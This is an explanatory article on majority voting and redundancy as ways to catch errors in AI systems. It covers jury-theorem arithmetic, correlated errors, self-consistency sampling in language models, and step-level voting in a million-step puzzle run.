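# Redundancy and majority voting for catching errors in AI systems

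## What does a majority vote among AI systems do, and when does it work?

Redundancy, in engineering, means giving a job to more parts than it needs, so that the whole keeps working when one part fails. In a majority vote, a common form of redundancy, several machines compute the same result, and a counting device passes on the output that more than half of them produced. Engineers have built computers this way since the 1950s. Developers now do much the same with AI systems, whose mistakes are hard to predict and often hard to spot in a single answer. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) lists fact checking, code review and grading other models' answers among the current uses. The votes may come from different models or from one model answering several times. Either way, each voter is a *member*, and the members that vote on the same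 question form a *panel*.

A majority vote among AI systems removes mistakes that the systems make separately, but not mistakes they make together. We can calculate how many mistakes it removes using elementary probability, but the calculation assumes conditions that AI systems only partly meet.

### Detecting an error and correcting one

Suppose a company asks three AI systems whether a proposed software change would delete customer records. The correct answer is yes. Two systems answer yes and one answers no. The majority answer is yes, so the third system's mistake does no harm.

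If the company used only two systems and one answered yes and the other no, it would know that one was wrong but not which one. Two systems are therefore enough to detect an error, and the company can then abstain by holding the change back or asking a person. Correcting the error without outside help takes a third system. Course notes on redundant hardware from Florida State University make the same distinction and add that voting fails when two of three modules break down in the same way and outvote the one that still works. On a yes-or-no question, any two systems that are wrong fail in the same way because there is only one wrong answer.

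Using two systems to detect errors can work better than using three to outvote them. If each system errs on one question in ten, independently of the others, two systems will both be right on 81% of questions, disagree on 18% and both be wrong on 1%. About 1.2% of the answers they agree on are therefore wrong, compared with 2.8% of the answers from a majority vote of three such systems. However, the pair leaves the 18% of questions on which it disagrees unanswered. That is tolerable if someone is available to answer them, but it makes the pair useless if the system has to act at once.

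### The arithmetic of independent errors

Let *e* be the probability that a member gives the wrong answer, and let the errors be independent, so that one member's failure on a question says nothing about whether another fails on it. A majority of three is wrong in two situations. Either exactly two members err, which for any particular pair has probability e²(1 − e), and there are three possible pairs; or all three err, with probability e³. The total is

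3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 3e² − 2e³.

For e = 0.1 this is 0.030 − 0.002 = 0.028, or 2.8%. With five members, the vote is wrong when three, four or five of them err, which has probability 10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵, or 0.86% at e = 0.1.

| Error rate of one member | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
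| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting helps most when the members are already accurate. If each member errs 1% of the time, a vote among three cuts the error rate by a factor of more than thirty. If each errs 40% of the time, the vote reduces the error rate only slightly, and above 50%, every added pair of members increases the panel's error rate.

The general result about majority voting is the jury theorem, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's *Essai* of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a choice between two options, one of them correct. If every voter is right with the same probability *p*, greater than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

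Adding two voters to a panel of odd size can change the outcome only if the existing vote had a margin of one. Two correct new voters then turn a wrong majority into a right one, and two mistaken ones do the reverse. If each voter is correct with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, the probabilities of these two events are in the ratio qp² to pq², which is p to q. The new voters are therefore more likely to correct the outcome than to spoil it exactly when p exceeds one half.

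These figures are averages over all the votes a panel might cast, so a user who sees the actual vote can better judge whether the majority is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority leading by *d* votes is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where *p* is each member's chance of being right and *q* is its chance of being wrong. For a given *p*, this probability depends only on the lead, not on the size of the panel. Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.938, but after an 8–6 split the figure is 0.845, the same as for two such advisers who agree. The majority in a 2–1 split is as likely to be right as a single member. For three members with a 10% error rate each, the 2.8% figure averages over unanimous votes, which are wrong about once in 730 cases, and split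 votes, which are wrong once in ten.

### From juries to machines

Condorcet's theorem was largely forgotten after his death until the economist Duncan Black revived interest in it in a 1958 book. Computer builders took up voting to solve a different problem, the random failure of relays and vacuum tubes. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine made of such parts could be dependable. His basic idea was to feed the same data to several identical machines at once and accept the majority result as true. He called the part that counts the votes a majority organ. It has three input lines and passes on whatever at least two of them carry.

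Von Neumann assumed that the majority organ itself can fail. If it malfunctions with probability ε, and each input is wrong with probability η, the output is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). The factor 3η² − 2η³ is the three-member formula again. The first term, ε, is the minimum error rate, since no output can be more reliable than the last component that handles it. He showed that repeated rounds of voting can hold errors down only if ε is below one sixth, and that with ε at 8% the error rate settles at around 10%. To get below the minimum, he proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of lines and reading the state of the bundle as a whole, so that the result does not depend on any single component.

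A simpler scheme became standard engineering practice under the name *triple modular redundancy*. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked it out at IBM for space and military computers that nobody could repair while they ran. They write the formula in terms of reliability, the probability *R* that a module does not fail, and get 3R² − 2R³. Their leading example is a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which it does with probability 0.37. Tripling the whole computer lowers that probability to 0.31, by their formula, because 0.37 is below one half. But if the designer divides the computer into 60 modules, triples each and votes after each, the probability rises to 0.95, because every module is reliable enough for voting to help.

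The NASA Office of Logic Design describes triple modular redundancy with majority voting as a popular way to make computer logic more reliable. Aircraft builders may also triplicate parts of fly-by-wire and hydraulic control systems, according to a reference entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

### Conditions behind the formula

The error rates in the table hold only if four things are true, and for AI systems none of them comes free.

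First, the members must be better than chance on the question at hand, not just on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a judge who may be right about most defendants but wrong more often than not in cases where the witnesses seem honest and are lying. Suppose each member errs on 10% of questions overall, with a 4% chance of error on nine questions in ten and a 64% chance on the tenth, which is misleading. A vote among three members then reduces the overall error rate to 7.5%, rather than the 2.8% shown in the table. Five members do very slightly worse than three, and the error rate rises back towards 10% as the panel grows further, because a big panel is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

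The errors must also be independent. Members that never communicate can still make correlated errors because, as the Encyclopedia warns, a common cause such as a misleading piece of evidence can affect several votes. Von Neumann thought it more realistic to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network, but he assumed independence as the simpler case. In the extreme case, where three members with a 10% error rate always fail on the same questions, the vote is also wrong 10% of the time, so adding the second and third members gains nothing. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reports that language models' errors do often fall on the same cases, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) accordingly treats the independence assumption as a central concern for any safety claim that rests on voting.

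A majority vote also requires a way to tell which outputs count as the same answer. This is easy when two systems both answer "no", but two plans for moving a database may be equally good and differ in every line. Votes also scatter when there are many possible answers, which is why *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) limits the favourable result to binary choices and multiple-choice questions with fewer than five options.

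The last requirement is a reliable vote counter. By von Neumann's formula, a counter that fails 1% of the time raises the error rate of three members that each err 10% of the time from 2.8% to 3.7%, which is tolerable. If the members err only 1% of the time, the same counter yields an error rate of 1.03%, slightly worse than a single member without a vote. Lyons and Vanderkulk found the same limit. With voting circuits that work with probability 0.999, their example computer is most reliable when divided into about 1,000 modules. Dividing it further lowers reliability because each new module adds voting circuits that can fail. Ordinary software counts yes and no votes very reliably, but the counter becomes a concern when it has to judge whether two passages of free text give the same answer, particularly if the judge is another language model with its own error rate.

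### Where the members come from

Most of these panels consist of language models, which are programs that continue text. Developers train a language model on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it (its *weights*) until it predicts well which word or fragment of a word comes next. Given a question, or *prompt*, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment. It picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This random picking is called *sampling*, and one complete output is a *sample*. Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

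A setting called *temperature* controls how random a model's output is. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model puts 80% on "yes" and 20% on "no", a temperature of 1 leaves those figures unchanged, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to 67% and 33%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable fragment, so the samples are practically identical and voting has practically no effect.

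A developer who wants several members has four main ways to get them.

| Way to obtain members | What differs between members | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples from one model | The random picks | Weights, training data, prompt |
| Reworded prompts to one model | The random picks and the wording | Weights, training data |
| Retrained copies of one design | The weights, through a different random start or a different selection of data | Design, source of data, training method |
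| Models from different developers | Weights, design, and some of the data and methods | Much public text, similar methods, the question and its documents |

Repeated samples from one model are the cheapest option. For a fixed model and prompt, they meet the independence condition on each question, since one run has no effect on the next, but they are all drawn from the same set of probabilities. If the model is 60% likely to answer a particular question wrongly, the vote moves towards the wrong answer as samples are added, as in the bottom row of the earlier table. Voting therefore helps only on questions where the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

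Rewording the prompt, or changing the order of the options or the accompanying examples, can help with mistakes caused by the wording, but not with facts the model has learned wrongly. Retraining can change what the model has learned, but it costs far more. It also has the longest history. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) traces the idea of treating neural-network ensembles as voting systems to work from 1990, including Hansen and Salamon's. It credits that idea with influencing *bagging*, in which each copy learns from a different random selection of the training data, and *boosting*, in which each new member concentrates on the cases that earlier ones got wrong.

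Models from different developers seem the natural choice when a mistake would be serious, because they differ in the most ways. They can still share errors, since their developers draw on much of the same public writing. The members of any vote also receive the same question. If the documents that come with the software change in the opening example describe it wrongly, every member reads the same false description.

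*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses three AI classifiers to identify members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. All three run on the same model, but their prompts use either fixed worked examples, "temporal" examples, or a sliding window over the recording. Individually, they are right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. Their majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best of them. The paper acknowledges that the classifiers are not independent and says the result matches what Condorcet's theorem would predict under weak positive correlation. The correlation looks stronger than that, because a majority vote of three independent classifiers with the same accuracies would be right 94.3% of the time, an error rate of 5.7% rather than 12.3%. These classifiers, which share all their weights, missed most of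 the gain that independent ones would have achieved.

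## Which errors disappear when one model is asked the same question many times?

The simplest panel is a single model sampled repeatedly, and the standard way to use one is *self-consistency*. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted language models to write out their reasoning before answering, which is known as *chain-of-thought prompting*. They drew 40 samples for each question, kept only the text after "The answer is", and returned the most common answer. This is a *plurality vote*, in which the winner needs more votes than any other answer but not necessarily more than half.

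The method assumes that mistakes tend to produce different answers, whereas correct solutions to an arithmetic problem all produce the same number. If the correct answer is $18, and four of ten samples reach it while the other six each reach a different wrong answer, the vote returns $18 even though most of the samples are wrong. Free-text answers would need to be grouped by meaning before the vote.

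In the original experiments, voting produced large gains on some tasks and little or none on others. PaLM-540B, then one of Google's biggest models, solved 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in a test called GSM8K when it gave one answer at temperature zero, and 74.4% with a vote among 40 samples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. A much smaller model, UL2-20B, gained almost nothing on tasks where it had no skill. It tracked a series of coin flips correctly 50.4% of the time with one answer and 50.5% with the vote. When asked to join the last letters of words, it got every question wrong with either method.

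### Convergence on the modal answer

For a fixed question and prompt, a model has some probability of giving each possible answer. The most probable one is its *modal answer*. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability, so the vote eventually returns the modal answer, whether or not it is correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in the same limit, the probability that the correct answer gets more votes than a rival tends to 1 if the correct answer is more probable, to 0 if it is less probable, and to one half if the two are equally probable.

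*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound on how quickly the vote settles. If a question has *m* possible answers and the modal answer leads the next one by a probability γ, then *K* samples return the modal answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2).

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, checked a factual claim by choosing among four verdicts. It picked the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, a lead of 0.22. By the bound, a vote among 236 samples returns the wrong verdict with at least 99% probability, so voting is less accurate here than a single sample. More samples from the same model cannot fix this error, but a different model might if its most common answer is different.

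When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) reports a set of problems where the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of them. The correct answer was still the most common one on 45%, because the wrong answers were scattered. The earlier condition that each member must be right more than half the time is therefore stricter than necessary for questions with many possible answers.

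### Two models with the same score

Two models can both score 95% on a test of yes-or-no questions but make errors in different ways. The first has a 95% chance of getting each question right. The second is always right on 95% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. A majority vote among three samples cuts the first model's error rate from 5% to 0.7%, and five samples cut it to 0.1%, but the second model's error rate stays at 5% with any number of samples.

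Asking each question once cannot distinguish these models, but asking twice can. The first model will give conflicting answers to 9.5% of questions and the second to none. Real models fall somewhere between the two. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) associate errors that vary between samples with slips in reasoning, and errors that recur in every sample with missing knowledge. PaLM-540B's results fit that account, since voting removed about 41% of its errors on GSM8K but only 8% on CommonsenseQA. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no numerical test to predict which kind of error will dominate a task.

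### When more samples lower accuracy

Voting tends to help on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurt on questions where it is wrong. When a set contains both kinds, the gains and losses can level off at different rates, so accuracy may rise with the first few extra samples and fall with later ones.

Suppose every question has two possible answers. The model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

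| Samples in the vote | Accuracy on the 80% questions | Accuracy on the 45% questions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 42.5% | 66.1% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 40.7% | 67.4% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 37.9% | 67.9% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| 51 | over 99.9% | 23.6% | 61.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Two extra samples can change the result only when the vote has a margin of one. On the 80% questions, such close votes soon become rare, and going beyond nine samples barely improves accuracy. Votes on the 45% questions stay close for much longer, so each extra pair of samples keeps turning some right results into wrong ones. From 45 samples onwards, the vote is less accurate than a single answer over the full set of questions.

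Chen and colleagues worked out this two-group case in general. Let a fraction α of the questions be easy, with a probability p₁ above one half of a correct answer, and let the others be hard, with a probability p₂ below one half. When accuracy rises and then falls, the best number of samples is, up to rounding,

K* = 2 ln[ (α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

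For the example above this gives 2 ln 6 / ln 1.547, or 8.2, and the best odd number of samples is in fact nine. Accuracy can also fall first and then rise. If 40% of questions have p₁ = 0.85 and the rest have p₂ = 0.1, accuracy falls from 40% to 39.2% with three samples and then climbs back towards 40%, because the majority vote becomes reliably wrong on the hard questions sooner than it becomes reliably right on the easy ones.

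Accuracy also rose and then fell in their experiments with GPT-3.5, as they went from 2 to 1,000 samples per claim on 500 claims from AVERITEC, the fact-checking set that supplied the 34% example. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) extends the theory from two groups of questions to any mixture of difficulties, and shows that some mixtures make accuracy change direction infinitely often. An improvement from one sample to five therefore doesn't guarantee a further improvement at fifty.

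An average can also hide how many questions voting makes worse. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages still rose because the gains on some questions were very large, up to 66 percentage points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

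These models are weak at the task, and one starts close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the proportions would not carry over to a strong model. The same mechanism would apply to questions the strong model usually gets wrong. A user who cares about average accuracy may still want to use voting, but it is less useful for someone who mainly asks hard questions.

### What voting still adds for reasoning models

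Many recent systems are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, and these leave fewer errors for a vote to correct. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 98% correctly with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. The 15 samples used about 15 times as many tokens, the fragments of text by which developers measure and charge for output. The smaller Flash-Lite gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, at 20 times the cost.

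Loo concludes that the method has become wasteful as a default. That seems fair for routine questions, but Pro's error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, with at least half of that reduction coming from the first three samples. The extra samples are worthwhile if one mistake costs far more than fifteen answers. The study is also small. Flash-Lite answered 250 questions, so its 0.4-point gain is a single question. In addition, a second model chose the most consistent answer, so the study did not test a strict majority vote.

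A larger experiment separates the effect of reasoning from other differences between models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning mode users can switch on or off without changing its weights, and four other models for a broader comparison. Counting each Qwen3 size once with reasoning on and once with it off, there were eight models. Each answered 1,171 problems from five test sets eight times, for 74,944 samples.

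Althoubi measured the probability that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If *n* samples are wrong and n_a of them give the answer *a*, this probability is the sum of n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)) over the distinct wrong answers. On MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51% when the smaller Qwen3 model reasoned, and it rose in all ten comparisons of the same weights with reasoning on and off. Since the reasoning mode makes fewer mistakes, Althoubi repeated the test on problems that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice. Reasoning still raised the probability in all nine comparisons with enough such problems.

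This is bad for voting, which relies on wrong answers being scattered. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models, which started at around 95%, and by 3.5 points for non-reasoning models, which started between 84% and 90%. In both groups, voting cut the error rate by about a quarter.

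Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to samples in which the model appears more confident. Across the eight models and five test sets, none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain count after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues found much the same in 2022 with PaLM-540B, which scored 74.1% on GSM8K when each sample was weighted by its probability and 74.4% with a plain vote.

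Neither Loo nor Althoubi tested the strongest models of late 2026. For the models they did test, a few extra samples removed some errors, specifically on questions where the model's most common answer was correct.

### Coverage

Even when the vote returns the wrong answer, the right one may be among the samples. *Coverage* is the fraction of questions for which at least one sample is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that *k* samples include a correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A question with p = 1% has a 63% chance of at least one correct answer in 100 samples, and 99.996% in 1,000. But if some wrong answer is much more common, the vote will almost never pick the correct one. Coverage can therefore keep rising long after the vote's accuracy has levelled off.

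Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured both quantities in *Large Language Monkeys*, using up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 mathematics problems, the coverage of a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, meaning the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried to select one answer from the samples, either by majority vote or with reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the most that any of these methods improved was from selecting the correct answer on 40.50% of problems to 41.41%.

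That gap matters most when there is a way to check answers other than counting them. Brown and colleagues also gave a programming model real software faults to fix, with a set of tests to check each attempted repair. It fixed 15.9% of the faults with one sample and 56% with 250, because the tests could identify a repair that succeeded only once. A good test suite is therefore a better way to choose between candidate programs than a vote, which would discard the rare correct one.

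Coverage can also make a model look better than it is. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches 94% coverage with ten samples, so high coverage on such a test is not evidence of knowledge.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A system can also abstain when the votes are too divided, for example by answering only if at least 80% of samples agree. For the model that is 95% reliable on every yes-or-no question, requiring three samples to be unanimous leaves about 14% of questions unanswered, and only one in 6,860 of its answers is wrong. For the model that is always wrong on a fixed 5% of questions, the three samples always agree, so the system never abstains and the error rate remains 5%.

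Given enough samples, the share of votes for the leading answer estimates the model's probability of giving that answer. Its value as a warning depends on whether the model tends to be right when it is consistent, and the evidence on this varies a good deal by task. Using the two Qwen3 models, Althoubi compared agreement in randomly chosen pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer had the higher agreement in 92% to 96% of pairs on MATH-500 and in 81% to 89% on the other test sets.

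On hard science questions, high agreement can be almost no evidence that an answer is right. When Bahuguna grouped the GPQA Diamond questions by agreement, the winning answers in the highest group were right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B was right more often when its agreement was low. Bahuguna has no explanation for this failure. Althoubi cites a similar result by Ding (2026), in which GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. The figure is rough because students on a university course collected the samples without recording the exact model versions. Ding also found that shuffling the answer options cut the majority's accuracy from 50% to 29%, which suggests that some of the agreement came from the options' positions in the list.

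Errors that every sample repeats are the hardest to catch. Tan and colleagues (2025), in an experiment Althoubi also describes, tested a detector that measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 on errors that differed between samples and 0.46 on errors that all fifteen samples shared. Changing the agreement threshold can't fix this, because the samples agree completely on these questions.

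Agreement among the answers is a safer guide to when to stop sampling. In a planned vote of 15, the system can stop as soon as eight samples give the same answer, because the other seven cannot change the result. Stopping even earlier saves more samples, with a small risk of changing the result. Loo cites a 2023 method, Adaptive-Consistency, that cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 7.9 and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. Bahuguna drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise went on to a vote of 64. This needed 63% of the usual samples for Qwen and 71% for Llama. It saved money and kept accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote, but it corrected no additional errors.

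An alarm can also go off too often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* calculates how frequently a panel appears divided even when its members are independent and competent. It defines *visible dissent* as at least two votes on each side of a yes-or-no question. If each of *K* members is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, then for four or more members the chance of visible dissent is

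1 − q^(K−1)(Kp + q) − p^(K−1)(Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one member is right and that at most one is wrong. Both shrink towards zero as the panel grows, so visible dissent becomes nearly certain unless the members are perfect. With 20 members who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel is visibly divided in about 61% of cases. Abstaining whenever two members dissent would lose most of the panel's benefit.

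If each member of a panel is less than 80% accurate, visible dissent becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 14 members at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%. At 80% accuracy or above, it never happens, however large the panel. Adding members beyond this point still makes the majority of a competent panel more reliable, so the point can't be used to decide when to stop adding them.

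The formula is exact for repeated samples from one model on one yes-or-no question, because such samples are independent and equally likely to be right. Swapping *p* and *q* doesn't change its result. Fourteen samples are visibly divided 95% of the time whether the model is right on 70% of its attempts or on 30%, but the majority is right with probability 0.938 in the first case and 0.062 in the second. Dissent alone is therefore not a sign that a vote has failed. The size of the majority is more informative, as the earlier example of an 8–6 split showed, but only if the user has reason to think the model is better than chance on the question.

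Too little dissent can be more worrying. In the paper's simulations of 14 members with 70% accuracy, making their errors strongly correlated reduced visible dissent from 95% of questions to 63%. Unanimous wrong votes occurred about once in 66 questions, compared with about once in 20 million for independent members. An operator could check for correlated errors by comparing how often a panel splits with the formula's prediction, after allowing for differences in difficulty. The allowance is needed because a mixture of easy and hard questions also lowers the rate of dissent. If 14 independent members had 51% accuracy on half the questions and 89% on the other half, they would still average 70% but would visibly disagree on only 73% of questions.

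## Can voting at every step keep a very long task free of errors?

The votes described so far each settle a single question. An AI *agent*, a program in which a language model takes one action after another towards a goal, may have to get hundreds or thousands of decisions right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance that all *s* steps succeed is p^s. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance is 36.6% for 100 steps, 0.004% for 1,000, and about 1 in 10^4365 for a million. An even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate of about one in 1.4 million per step.

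*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built at the Cognizant AI Lab that solved a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake by voting on every step. Voting only on the finished results would not have helped, because practically none of them would have been right. Voting at every step can stop errors from accumulating over a very long task, but only if the model's most common answer is right each time. Later work has found that this condition can fail in puzzles of fewer than 200 steps.

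### How MAKER works

Each call to the model makes one small decision. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the previous move and the current state of the task. The model returns the next move and the resulting state, which go into the prompt for the next step. The prompt leaves out the rest of the earlier work because a long record of past steps tends to make a model's output less reliable.

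MAKER samples each step repeatedly until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. This *lead-by-k* rule takes few samples when the answers mostly agree and more when they are split, whereas self-consistency usually takes a fixed number.

MAKER counts a response only if it is short enough and follows the required format. Otherwise, it discards the response and draws another. Meyerson and colleagues call this *red-flagging*. The check doesn't test whether the move is right, which the system has no way to determine.

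### The chance of finishing without an error

Suppose that a sample is right with probability *p* and that all wrong samples agree on the same rival answer, which is the worst case for the vote. Any series of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead contains exactly *k* more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a series of the same length that ends with the rival *k* ahead. The first series is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, however long they are. The probability that the vote picks the right answer is therefore

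1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This is the earlier formula for a majority with a given lead, since MAKER always stops at the same lead. For a task of *s* steps, the probability that every vote is right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With p = 0.99, a lead of three leaves an error rate of about one in 970,000 per step, which gives a 36% chance of finishing a million steps. A lead of four lowers the error rate to one in 96 million and raises the chance of finishing to 99%.

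Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about p/(1 − p), which is 99 in this example. A task 99 times as long therefore needs a lead only one vote larger. In general, to finish with probability *t*, the lead must be at least about

ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)),

rounded up, so it grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Each sample moves the lead towards the right answer by 2p − 1 votes on average, so a step takes about k/(2p − 1) samples.

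| Accuracy of one sample | Lead needed for a 90% chance of finishing a million steps | Average samples per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 19 | 48 |
| 60% | 40 | 200 |

The method is cheap when the model is already good at each step. As accuracy approaches one half, the cost rises without limit.

### Why each vote should cover one decision

A developer could save calls by asking for many moves at once and voting on whole sequences, but long sequences rarely match. If each decision is right with probability *p*, a call that returns *m* decisions gets them all right with probability p^m. At 99% accuracy per decision, that is 37% for 100 decisions and one in 23,000 for 1,000.

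Meyerson and colleagues compare the right sequence with a rival that goes wrong at one particular decision, which has probability (1 − p)p^(m−1). The right sequence is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as the rival, so a small lead is still enough to choose between them. But most samples match neither and add nothing to the count. If producing one decision costs *c*, the expected cost of the whole task is roughly

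csk / (p^(m−1)(2p − 1)).

The term p^(m−1) makes the cost grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a vote. With p = 0.99 and a fixed lead, voting on ten decisions at a time costs 9% more than voting on one. Voting on 100 multiplies the cost by 2.7, and voting on 1,000 by about 23,000. The required lead falls a little because there are fewer votes to win, but this saves far less than the wasted samples cost.

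### The million-step run

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the puzzle in its tests of newer models, such as GPT-5 Pro, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves and lets errors compound quickly. In the earlier experiments that Meyerson and colleagues set out to improve on, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

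Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require 1,048,575 moves. They first measured error rates on randomly selected steps and found that these barely changed as the number of disks increased. Small models without a reasoning mode had error rates similar to those of more advanced reasoning models. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini because it had the lowest expected total cost among the proprietary models they compared. They calculated that a lead of three votes was enough for a target success rate of 95%. By the formula, this holds if the model errs on no more than about one step in 270.

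The run needed over three million calls and produced no errors. Three votes settled most steps, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially as voting continued. The simpler rule of accepting the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some samples the model read one of the lists backwards. It treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where it was at the bottom, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these samples then put disk 13 at the start of the peg's list, and others put it at the end. Because MAKER counts the move and the resulting state together, the votes for this one wrong move were split between two answers. The right answer eventually won, and samples drawn afterwards increased its lead.

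### Errors that strike the same step twice

Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps to look for steps that the model gets wrong every time. It got no step wrong in both runs. Independent errors would produce this result, but the test was too small to rule out rare steps of this kind. Zero in 10,000 is statistically compatible with up to about 300 of them in the full puzzle.

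The full run gave a better test of whether errors were independent. If they were, Meyerson and colleagues expected the first two votes to both be wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. The actual number was much higher when they kept long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, but it fell when they discarded those responses.

Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long response, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, so it found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions. It kept rechecking the rules until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Long responses were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them mattered because they tended to occur on the same steps, where they could have won a vote.

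If a fraction *v* of responses passes the check, discarding the rest multiplies the number of calls by 1/*v*. Each replacement takes little compute because each call makes only one decision.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that most mistakes on this puzzle are random slips. It gave models an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk version with randomly labelled disks, so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Their accuracy fell as the number of moves grew, in the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

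### One hard step can defeat the vote

The calculation for a million steps assumes the same *p* for every step, but a task can't succeed more often than its hardest step. Suppose one step has *p* = 0.4 and all the others are perfect. With a lead of three, that step, and therefore the whole task, succeeds 23% of the time. Raising the lead to ten lowers the figure to 1.7%, because the most likely answer at that step is wrong.

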